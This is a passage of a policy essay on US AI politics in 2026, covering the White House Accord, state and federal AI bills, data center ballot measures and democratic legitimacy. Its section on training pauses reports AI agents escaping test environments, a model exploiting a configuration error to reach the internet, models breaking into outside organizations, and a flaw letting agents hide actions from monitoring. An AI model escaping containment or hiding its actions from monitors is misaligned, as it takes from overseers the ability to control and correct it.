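Sacks made his charge at a Politico event in mid-September. Some evidence for it appeared about a week later. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) relayed a report by Pirate Wires, a technology publication, that the public relations firm DEY. had sent an email on 9 September trying to book an interview for Coxon. The firm also works with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and it had booked interviews in advance for the institute's head, Nate Soares, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. On the day of the email, a Fox News host asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties, and he replied, "Not at all."

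Coxon told the Washington Post that he had not worked with any organization to promote the announcement before he posted it, but that he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to spread it. The email is from the day after his resignation, so it doesn't contradict what he told the Post, but if Pirate Wires is right, his answer to Fox was misleading. Pirate Wires' account rests partly on two anonymous sources, and neither Coxon nor the firm answered its questions.

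The firm's involvement would support a narrow version of Sacks's claim, that professionals helped publicize the warning. It would not show that they invented the danger or that Coxon didn't believe it.

### The UN, China and the White House Accord

By late September the discussion had moved from Congress to diplomacy and the White House. Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September, and Altman called for global cooperation to reduce the risks of rapid progress.

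Two days later, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement. Because Trump had renamed all AI "super intelligence", the American title doesn't show that the two sides agreed to discuss machines that surpass people. The arrangement could still help in an emergency, and it is some evidence against the assumption that China would never discuss the subject.

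On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, reported that the accord covered internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it has no legal force, so no court could punish a company for dismissing its auditor.

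Amodei had asked two weeks earlier for a limit on the pace of development, but the terms reported by the AP did not include one. Meta and Nvidia signed, although Mark Zuckerberg had rejected a common pace and Jensen Huang had said the country needed no new laws. The accord probably contained little that either man objected to. It also fit Trump's view that a strong president is a sufficient guardrail, since the companies made their promises to him and Congress was not involved.

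Trump had said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. Clayton may be able to use powers his agencies have under other laws, but the accord is voluntary and gives him no new way to compel a company to do anything.

The events of these four weeks differ a great deal in whom they bind:

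| Type of action | Examples | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | Calls for action by dozens of members of Congress; the Security Council briefing | Nobody |
| Voluntary commitments | The White House Accord; promises by Anthropic and OpenAI to admit outside evaluators | The companies, for as long as they choose |
| Diplomatic arrangements | The US–China dialogue and incident channel | The two governments, for as long as they choose |
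| Bills | The ban on superintelligence; the kill switch bill | Nobody, unless Congress passes them |
| Binding measures | The two California laws; Newsom's executive order | Those the laws cover; California's state agencies |

The only binding measures in the table come from California, whose legislature had finished its work on the two laws before Coxon resigned.

### From October to December

Specialists soon turned to arguing over the details of a federal law. In the autumn someone leaked a draft safety bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, if an independent evaluator's assessment supported this. The bill would also have overridden some state safety laws. In *Anthropic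 Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi argued that the federal standard was too weak to justify overriding the states.

Cimino replied that Anthropic would narrow the part on state law. He also admitted that the draft left out some of Amodei's ideas about pacing because they were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become legislation. So a member of Congress who agreed with Amodei in September that companies must slow down had no legislative text from Anthropic that would require it.

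Politicians were also tiring of the people who had given the warnings. Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that by 24 October lawmakers and the White House had come to see AI's leaders as a political liability. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes new regulation, cited an October New York Times/Siena poll in which less than 1 percent of the electorate named AI and data centers as the most important issue in their vote for Congress. More than half of voters in Ohio, Texas and Mississippi called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, but the institute noted that AI ranked last among the issues in several of NBC's exit polls.

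Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and some soon called for AI hearings or restrictions, according to the Cato Institute. The institute expected the White House to resist broad rules and states to fill the gap. It thought the parties were more likely to agree on narrower subjects such as privacy, chatbots and children's safety. Cato would welcome a federal stalemate, but its forecast is plausible because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Sanders, meanwhile, returned to data centers, on which voters already had strong views, and cited local votes against them as grounds for a national ban.

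AI remained in the news in late November, this time because of a controversy over Nvidia and the sale of advanced chips to China. Chips matter to superhuman AI because companies need them to train larger models, but people can argue about selling them to a rival country without asking whether anyone should build superhuman AI.

Most of what the likely Democratic candidates for president in 2028 had said about regulating AI still dated from September. Pete Buttigieg, a former transportation secretary, gave one of the clearest answers on 13 September, when he said on television that "of course" AI posed a threat to humanity and called for regulation like that of aviation or nuclear energy. Khanna and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had co-sponsored the bill to ban superintelligence. But Ocasio-Cortez also shifted the focus from AI to billionaires when she told her supporters that the greatest threat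 to humanity was the "tech oligarchs themselves".

Other politicians moved towards subjects that were easier to campaign on. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona had urged Washington to "wake up" after Coxon's posts. The boldest part of the plan he published later that month was a trust fund that could retrain workers whose jobs AI threatened. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland built his plan around protecting people, workers and children. Job losses may well come sooner than superhuman AI, so neither plan is evidence of denial, but both fit the pattern of the midterm campaign.

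Democrats who called for action in September often meant action in 2027. Joe Morelle, a Democratic congressman from New York, said that AI should be one of the party's top priorities in the next Congress, and Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. Jeffries had not decided in September whether to create one in the House. Republican leaders decide which bills get a vote until the new Congress meets in January.

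## Does political inattention speed up frontier development?

A government that never discusses superhuman AI is unlikely to pass a law that slows companies down. But its silence speeds up development only if it would otherwise have passed such a law and the law would have worked. Nobody can observe what would have happened if voters had paid attention to AI in the 2024 elections. The next best evidence comes from comparing what governments did about AI issues that voters noticed with what they did about issues that voters mostly ignored.

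### Theories of inattention

In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that people exercise power both by winning government decisions and by confining public debate to issues that are "comparatively innocuous" to them. They later called the second "nondecision-making". A researcher who counts only votes and laws will miss it, because the excluded issues never reach a vote.

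The early politics of data centers partly fit this pattern. *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics* (Tran, 2026) reports that technology companies often have local officials and utilities sign nondisclosure agreements that hide a project's water and electricity needs until the deal is nearly final. In Hermantown, Minnesota, officials discussed a Microsoft data center for more than a year without telling residents.

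Superhuman AI is a harder case for the theory. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that Bachrach and Baratz had mixed up issues that someone covertly keeps off the agenda with issues that a society's general habits and biases leave out. The parties' silence in 2024 looks like the second kind. There is no good evidence that AI companies arranged it, and their chief executives were publicly warning of catastrophe. Consultants did advise Democrats not to antagonize the industry's super PACs, but that was in 2026, long after the silence began.

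Companies may benefit from political inattention whether or not they cause it. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Pepper Culpepper (2011) compared the politics of corporate takeover rules in several countries with the politics of executive pay, which drew much more public attention. In the last chapter, he summarized his finding as "business power goes down as political salience goes up". When voters aren't watching, managers can shape the rules through skilled lobbying and legislators' deference, both of which he considered more important than campaign donations. *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, an introduction to later research, explains that governments need companies' expertise to understand complex and technical matters. Speaker Mike Johnson showed this kind of deference in September 2026 when he called Congress "less qualified" than AI developers.

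Culpepper's finding has limits. Simstich (2025), in *Policy Design Below the Political Radar*, points out that government specialists are also strongest when an issue has low salience, and their expertise can help them resist business. Companies may therefore do badly on an obscure issue if the officials handling it know enough. Culpepper was also explaining who influences rules. The claim about AI goes further by saying that this influence speeds up the technology, but companies might use it to get rules that don't affect their pace.

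Attention may not last long enough to change much. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" that begins before the public has noticed a problem. Alarm and enthusiasm suddenly follow, then people realize what a solution would cost, and interest declines. Finally, the issue leaves the center of attention after a brief time there, still largely unsolved. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested the idea and found that government organizations were most active on an issue during or immediately after the peak of public concern. If AI follows this pattern, legislators who wanted to act on the warnings of September 2026 have limited time to do so.

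### Three ways silence could speed things up

Political inattention could speed up frontier development most directly by leaving training without binding limits. No American law requires a frontier developer to get permission before it trains a larger model, or lets an official order it to stop because the model may be dangerous. Britain's Labour government promised binding rules in 2024 but had not introduced them by the end of 2025. If voters cared about such limits, politicians would have more reason to impose them.

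Companies also need land and electricity for data centers. A data center that gets little public attention can receive permits and a grid connection quickly, but opposition at county meetings may delay a project for years or stop it entirely. How quickly data centers open affects frontier development because training a larger model generally takes more computing power.

Voluntary promises are the third channel. Where there is no law, the public depends on commitments that companies can revise. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its own safety rules. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but under the new version it would no longer do so without a significant lead over a competitor. The change needed no vote outside the company, and no regulator could object. More attentive voters could not have blocked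 it either, but they might have made it embarrassing or led a legislature to write the old pledge into law.

The table compares five cases.

| Case | Voters' attention | What governments did | Effect on frontier development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers, 2025–2026 | High | Local limits and moratoriums; a pause in Texas; faster federal permits | Some projects blocked or delayed; effect on training unknown |
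| State laws on frontier AI | Low | California, New York and Illinois passed laws on transparency or audits | No known delay |
| Federal preemption, 2025 | Low | The Senate rejected it; the president then pursued it by executive order | Indirect, if it deters states from passing stricter laws |
| GAAIA and the FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Rising | No comprehensive federal law by early December | None yet |
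| Training pauses, 2026 | High by September | None that required a pause | Days or weeks |

### Data centers

Local opposition was holding up data center construction before it became a national campaign issue. According to Data Center Watch figures that Tran cites, opposition blocked or delayed 20 proposed projects worth $98 billion between April and June 2025, about two-thirds of those the group was tracking that quarter. Towns and counties in at least 14 states had passed moratoriums by April 2026. In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a bill for a one-year statewide moratorium, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

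On 3 November, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centers and supported new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Citizens had initiated more than half of the measures, and the campaign group Data Center Resistance estimated that technology companies and their allies had outspent local opponents by about 100 to 1, as Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reported. The group had a reason to exaggerate that ratio, but even a much smaller one would fit Culpepper's theory well, since the companies lost nearly everywhere once voters cared.

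The results affected less construction than some headlines suggested. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) used the word "ban" for all ten states, although the article mentions the vote in North Dakota. Some measures were severe. One in Kansas bans for ten years any data center that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it. But National Law Review, in an article advising developers and investors, notes that several measures apply only above a threshold such as 25 megawatts or for a period such as 180 days. A 25-megawatt limit is still a serious obstacle for frontier developers, whose largest sites use hundreds of megawatts.

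The measures also covered a small part of the country. The Cato Institute pointed out that 21 of those that passed were in Ohio. An early tally in *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, by Slade, Stockton and colleagues, put the total at 265,967 votes, 77 percent of them for restrictions. That total is well under 1 percent of the turnout in an American midterm election.

Texas may matter more, because it has over 400 data centers and by August was adding them faster than Virginia. Slade and colleagues report that Governor Greg Abbott, who had earlier encouraged companies to build there, paused all new data center connections to the grid during an energy audit. They write for More Perfect Union, an outlet that campaigns against the industry, and the pause may not cover every project. Abbott lost in November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised an immediate statewide moratorium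 on new approvals and construction. By More Perfect Union's count, at least 47 candidates who supported a federal moratorium won seats in Congress.

None of this shows how much training the restrictions prevented. Companies use data centers for many purposes besides training frontier models, and a developer that loses one site can look for another. The Cato Institute cites Google's $15 billion expansion in Malaysia as a sign of where the work may go. But Google might have expanded there anyway, and the institute opposes broad bans, so it has an interest in showing that they push business abroad. State law often protects projects that already have approval, and early commentary suggests that these projects have become more valuable because new rivals will find it harder to build. A local limit may therefore even help a large company that secured its sites early.

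Federal policy, by contrast, encouraged data center construction. In Executive Order 14318, Trump told agencies to speed up permits for data centers, including those on federal land. In response to anger over electricity bills, the White House got the major developers to sign a compact agreeing to pay the full cost of the new power generation and transmission their data centers need. The compact is nonbinding, so even one of the country's most prominent AI issues led only to a voluntary promise at the national level. Local governments passed the binding limits, probably because they control land use and their members have to answer to nearby residents.

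### State laws on frontier AI

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI even though few voters had demanded them, so inattention does not always prevent regulation. Illinois's SB 315 goes further than California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act by requiring outside auditors to check whether a company is following its own safety framework, according to Transformer. In June 2026, when all three laws had passed, only 1 percent of voters in Echelon's poll named AI as the country's biggest issue.

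Low attention may even have helped, because a legislator with technical training, such as Alex Bores, could work out the details of a bill with other specialists before it became a test of party loyalty. Simstich makes a similar point about expert officials, although she writes about the bureaucracy rather than elected members.

The content of the laws fits Culpepper better. All three deal with disclosure, reporting or audits, and none limits what a company may train. California's governor had vetoed the stricter SB 1047, and New York's had weakened the RAISE Act. Complying with the three laws adds paperwork and outside scrutiny, but a company can continue at the same pace. There appear to be no reports that any of the laws delayed a training run.

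Utah's experience shows how little it can take to stop an AI safety bill when few people are watching. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google employee, proposed that large frontier developers publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and face lawsuits from whistleblowers they had mistreated. His bill cleared a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that on 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and that the bill died in the senate. In June, Fiefia challenged a sitting state senator in the Republican primary and won with 69.5 percent of the vote. His AI bill may have had nothing to do with his victory, but it evidently didn't prevent it, and he plans to reintroduce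 the bill.

### Preemption

The companies' allies have also tried to remove state rules by federal action, with mixed results. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to take it out. The industry lost on a priority even though AI mattered little to most voters at the time, so voter inattention doesn't guarantee that companies win. Senators may have been listening to officials in their own states, who had an interest in keeping their powers.

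Five months later, Trump pursued much of the same goal without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some money from BEAD, a federal broadband program. In *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026), Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier argue that the order defied the voters, more than 70 percent of whom had said in a May 2025 survey that they wanted both state and federal regulators involved in AI policy. This supports Culpepper's point about salience, since a president can ignore an opinion that 70 percent of voters hold if few of them will base their vote on it.

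Sanders and Schneier go too far when they say the order "neutered" the states' ability to regulate AI. The administration's moves against state laws by late November 2026 were the order, a legislative framework published in March and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July. None of these was a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains. States kept legislating. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it.

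Threats can still have an effect without a ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it by Musk's xAI and the Justice Department. The privacy group EPIC said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. The administration's pressure may have worked, although Colorado could have had other reasons to change the law. The law's requirements were also not aimed mainly at frontier training.

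Even the industry's own estimate offers little evidence about that training. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that a CCIA economist calculated preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Nearly all of that is tax revenue he attributes to businesses adopting AI faster. The figure depends on the association's own assumptions and concerns how quickly people use AI more than how quickly companies make it more capable.

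### GAAIA and the FRONTIER Act

The Great American AI Act (GAAIA) gave Congress a chance to regulate frontier development before the September warnings. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a 269-page draft on 4 June 2026. It would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, $100 million a year and a system for licensing independent auditors. The auditors would have judged whether a company's precautions against catastrophic risks were adequate, a stricter test than the one in Illinois. In exchange, the draft would have overridden state laws on developing AI models for three years.

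Transformer called the bill the best and most serious AI safety bill so far but doubted that it would advance. House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a success before the midterms, and Republican leaders were reportedly skeptical too. Many AI safety groups opposed it because of the preemption. It also faced a procedural obstacle, since a single bill on so many subjects would have gone to as many as eight committees. Obernolte and Trahan split it up, and in July the House Science Committee cleared the parts sent to it, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

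The rules on catastrophic risk went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced on 23 July. It applies to developers that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) noted that the bill arrived the same week as news that OpenAI's agents had escaped. That incident cannot have prompted the bill, because the draft was already seven weeks old.

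Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI, supported the bill but thought it gave the government too little power. It wanted officials to be able to make companies fix gaps in their precautions early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Acting only then would be late for a danger that some of the companies expect to develop very quickly.

Public attention to AI rose steeply between June and November. Congress still did not pass the bill, but the proposal changed. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a new version with "floor preemption", under which states could keep any law that protects people better than the federal one. The new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December,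 and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

Culpepper's theory would predict both changes once voters care more. But Democrats had also just won the House, so Trahan would need fewer Republican votes in the next Congress. An election fought entirely over the cost of living might have given her the same freedom.

The bill's slow progress also shows why attention may not be enough. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special committee on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties did form an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which can write bills but can't pass them. Its timing fits the finding that official activity peaks during or just after public concern.

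### The training pauses

Companies paused training several times in 2026, though no law required it. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer after its models had broken into outside organizations during tests.

OpenAI paused frontier model training again in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its closed test environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws that allowed them to escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, after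 11 days.

These are the only clear cases known of anyone holding back frontier training that year, and each began with an incident. A company whose model has escaped may well stop training whether or not voters are paying attention, since an escaped model can damage the company too. This is evidence against the idea that political attention is the main thing that can slow development.

Attention may still have had some influence. The September pause came less than two weeks after Jacob Coxon's warning, when dozens of members of Congress were demanding action, and OpenAI might have been less cautious with less attention on the issue. The August pause is somewhat better evidence that an incident alone can prompt a pause, because it came before Coxon's posts. However, newspapers had by then been covering the Hugging Face attack for weeks.

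OpenAI ended the September pause in training when it decided that its repairs were sufficient. On 22 October, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research disclosed other weaknesses they had found earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two nonprofits had not verified this. Under a binding rule, an official might have made OpenAI wait for verification. The White House Accord, which Trump and the companies signed two days before training resumed, gave no one that power.

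### Competition, China and investment

Companies have strong reasons to move fast that don't depend on what voters think. The one they mention most often is competition, which is why Dario Amodei wants them to slow down together. Competition would probably drive development even if voters talked about superhuman AI every day, unless the government restricted all the companies at once.

Tran cites a projection that technology companies' capital spending could reach $650 billion in 2026, compared with $180 billion for America's large automakers, construction equipment firms, defense contractors and ExxonMobil combined. Technology companies' spending increased while opposition to data centers was growing. The projects blocked or delayed in spring 2025 were worth $98 billion, which is large even relative to that spending, but their owners would have spent the money over several years and may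 have spent it elsewhere.

Chip supply matters as well. In June the head of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, worried that supply would not meet demand for "a long time", according to Transformer. Faster permits may not help a developer that can't get enough chips to fill its building.

Rivalry with China gives governments their own reason to avoid limits. Neo Research, an AI safety group in Asia, estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, was about three to six months behind the Western frontier. An 11-day pause would not change who was ahead, but the extra year or two that Amodei wants might, unless China slowed down too. So a politician who had thought hard about superhuman AI could still reject a unilateral slowdown.

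Chip exports show that attention can change policy even when China is involved. In December 2025, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, though none had shipped. In late October, a scandal broke over Huang's links to Megaspeed, a customer accused of helping get restricted chips to China. Within four weeks the department moved to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips abroad and put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defense bill.

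The sharp contrast between quiet lobbying and public scandal supports Culpepper. But people were paying attention to espionage and a famous executive. The restrictions would slow Chinese developers but not American ones, which might even find chips easier to buy.

### Could attention speed development up?

The opposite hypothesis is that talk of superhuman AI makes companies build it faster. An investor who believes a company will soon have machines that surpass people may pay a great deal for its shares. A government with the same belief may treat the technology as a prize and help its own companies win it.

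In the first week of June 2026, Anthropic raised the possibility of a pause and also filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, with a valuation of $900 billion. Officials in the Trump administration were reportedly discussing whether the government should own part of the major AI companies, and Sam Altman had suggested that OpenAI could give it shares voluntarily. A government with a stake in these companies would profit from their growth and might become less willing to restrain them. The government already depends on their spending to some extent. David Sacks acknowledged that AI investment had accounted for about 40 percent of economic growth in 2025 and that a slowdown would risk a recession.

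This evidence doesn't show that attention to superhuman AI caused the investment. Anthropic also had fast-growing revenue, and an investor with no view about superintelligence can buy its shares because programmers pay for its software. Trump's order on data center permits cites economic competitiveness and national security, which were reasons to support the industry even if machines never surpassed people.

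Both hypotheses may be true of different people. Investors and security officials who think superhuman AI is near have a reason to speed it up, because they hope to profit from it or fear that a rival will get it first. Voters near proposed data centers have mostly tried to stop construction, and there is little sign that a frightened public would demand faster progress. But YouGov's September poll showed that many people both fear AI and want America to stay ahead of China. More talk about superhuman AI could strengthen either opinion.

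### Inattention as an enabling factor

An enabling factor removes an obstacle, which lets companies that already want to move fast do so, but it does not give them the motive. For AI companies, that motive comes from competition, investment and rivalry with China, which were pushing them to move fast in September and October 2026, when attention was at its highest.

The evidence from these cases that inattention helps developers is strongest for land and power. Projects went ahead more easily when residents did not know about them, and some stopped when residents found out. How much this affects frontier development is still uncertain, since nobody has traced a blocked site to a smaller or later model.

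There is moderate support for the idea that political inattention speeds up frontier development by leaving companies free to change their voluntary promises. Anthropic changed its pledge and OpenAI ended its pause without anyone's permission. The companies made more promises when attention rose, but those were voluntary too. Attention alone did not take away that freedom, at least in the first three months.

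The evidence is weakest for limits on training, the channel that matters most. No legislature has passed such a limit in response to public demand, so nobody has seen how one would affect the pace of development. The state laws show that politicians can regulate frontier developers without much public interest, and GAAIA shows that they can fail to do so as public interest grows. A strict law would plausibly need voters who cared about it, because the companies opposed even SB 1047. But this is an inference from Culpepper's work on other industries, and voters who cared might care more about beating China.

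The strongest case, voters' success in restricting data centers, is also weak evidence of what attention to superhuman AI would achieve, because those voters were mainly concerned about utility bills and land.

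## Can decisions about superhuman AI be legitimate if voters never debated them?

Even if political silence did nothing to speed up superhuman AI, people could still object that nobody had asked them about it. Their objection would be about legitimacy, which a decision has when the people bound by it have reason to accept it. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998) argued in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* that a case for legitimacy has to show why people have a moral duty to obey a government's decisions even when they would have preferred something else.

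### Participation, results and procedure

Scharpf found two arguments for obeying a government in Abraham Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. One is that government "by the people" deserves obedience because its decisions express what the people want, which he called input legitimacy. The other is that government "for the people" deserves it because it serves their common interest and solves problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation can't, which he called output legitimacy. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on how well officials conduct the process in between. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, judge that process by whether it is accountable, transparent, inclusive and open.

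Many theorists think good results can make up for a lack of participation, or participation for bad results. But Schmidt and Wood say a fair procedure can't make up for bad results or for shutting citizens out, while an unfair procedure can discredit both good results and citizens' participation. In a later German article, Scharpf wrote that he would now give results priority, because solving shared problems is the basic justification for having rulers.

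Researchers have started to apply these tests to AI. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) considers a technical standard for connecting AI agents to other software. Outsiders can contribute to the standard, which may strengthen participation, but the foundation that runs it caps the number of top-tier members and restricts who sits on its board.

Scharpf had governments in mind, which can tax and imprison people. A company can't make the public obey it, and it usually needs consent only from its investors, workers and customers. But Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that AI systems "already govern" and that private companies exercise public authority without recognizable authorization. That is debatable for a chatbot that people can ignore, but much more plausible for superhuman AI, because if the companies are right about it, people who never used it would also have to live with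 the consequences.

| Ground | A company decides to train a superhuman system | A government allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Executives and investors decide, without the public | Voters chose the government, but hardly any party told them what it would do about superhuman AI |
| Procedure | Safety rules that the company wrote and can change; outside evaluators if it admits them | No permit is necessary, so there is no hearing and no official has to give reasons |
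| Results | Unknown until the system exists | Unknown, and voters can punish a mistake only if it leaves them able to |

The government may never make a decision about superhuman AI, because companies need no permit to train a model. A citizen who objects therefore has no ruling to appeal and no official who approved the training to vote against at the next election.

Companies have done most to improve their procedures. Anthropic publishes a "constitution", the principles it uses to train its model Claude. Abiri (2026) argues in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* that transparency "is not the same as democratic authorization". He points to an earlier Anthropic experiment in which members of the public helped write such principles. Their version emphasized objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more than the company's own. Abiri takes this as proof that democratic input works, and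 wants the public to directly help draft the documents that govern AI training. But both constitutions were about how a model should behave, and the public had no say in whether Anthropic should build a more powerful one.

*The Right to AI* (2025) starts from the principle that people affected by a decision should have a part in it, and concludes that citizens must be able to deliberate on how AI uses data, what its goals are and how people can get redress. It has a similar gap, because all of these questions arise only after someone has decided to build the system.

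### The argument that nobody consented

Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* makes the bluntest case against the developers. It cites a 2016 interview in which Sam Altman said OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a governance board. Altman said that if he weren't involved, he would wonder why these people got to decide what happened to him. OpenAI never set up the board. Truthdig calls the promise a lie, but abandoning the plan doesn't prove that Altman was lying when he described it.

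The essay's best argument is an analogy. Suppose a fertilizer company in Toronto announced that its new compound might explode and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would rush to stop the company, and nobody would accept the reply that customers were free not to buy the product. The heads of AI companies have described the risks of their own work in comparable terms.

Truthdig is less convincing when it concludes that voters would probably end the whole AI enterprise if they could. It cites a Glassdoor survey in which the share of American employees with a favorable opinion of AI fell from 81 percent in 2019 to 43 percent. But a person can dislike the AI at work without wanting to ban it, and very few Americans told YouGov in September 2026 that they wanted to stop AI altogether. Using AI doesn't amount to consent either, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe hasn't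 agreed to a successor that might take her job or escape human control.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad agreement among scientists that developers will build it "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people signed the statement. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, among the signatories. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* also named the conservative commentator Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, a former national security official.

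In Scharpf's terms, the scientific condition is about results and the public one is about participation. The statement has no condition about procedure. It doesn't specify who would decide that the public had bought in, whether a poll would be enough or a vote would be necessary, or which country's public counts. Signatures can't settle whether the public has bought in, because the people who signed chose themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes how governments could carry out such a ban, postponing superintelligence, potentially for decades, until they had proper safeguards. That condition concerns safety more than public agreement.

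Three days before the statement, the institute had published a poll of 2,000 American adults on superhuman AI. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, classed 64 percent of them as not "bought in" to building superhuman AI under current conditions, 16 percent as bought in, and 16 percent as ambiguous. The group that was not bought in comprised the 30 percent of respondents who thought nobody should ever develop it and the 34 percent or so who would accept it once someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable.

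The poll is good evidence that the statement's second condition had not been met. It is much weaker evidence of support for a permanent ban, which fewer than a third of respondents wanted. The Future of Life Institute's own summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), found "a clear mandate" for caution and independent oversight.

### Objections

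Opponents can reply that societies have almost never voted on a technology before using it. Nobody held a referendum on electricity, the car or the internet, and few people now think those inventions illegitimate. Governments let companies sell them and made rules as the harms became clear. If each had required public agreement, a frightened majority might have blocked technologies that later generations were glad to have. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* goes further, calling the proposed ban a futile attempt to halt technological progress.

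That last point would make it pointless to ask for consent, since nobody could prevent the outcome. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) argues that companies encourage this impression by presenting their own decisions as historical necessity. It proposes public forums that would treat each step towards AGI as a choice. Starting a training run is certainly a choice. OpenAI stopped training its frontier models for 11 days in September 2026, and then decided to start again.

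A more serious objection is that voters elect governments partly so that they don't have to decide everything themselves. Scharpf links his two grounds of legitimacy to two roles a government can play. As the people's agent, it does what they have asked for, and as their trustee, it uses its own judgment on their behalf. Voters in 2016 had not debated how to handle a coronavirus, but that didn't make every later public health measure illegitimate. Respondents to the institute's poll also seem to favor delegation. When Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, the top three answers were international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientists, followed by technology companies.

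Delegation justifies decisions that a government makes and then has to defend, but it does little to justify a failure to decide. It also gives governments a reason to act without waiting for a public debate. AI companies say they can't slow down alone because a competitor would overtake them, and Scharpf argues that problems of this kind justify having a government.

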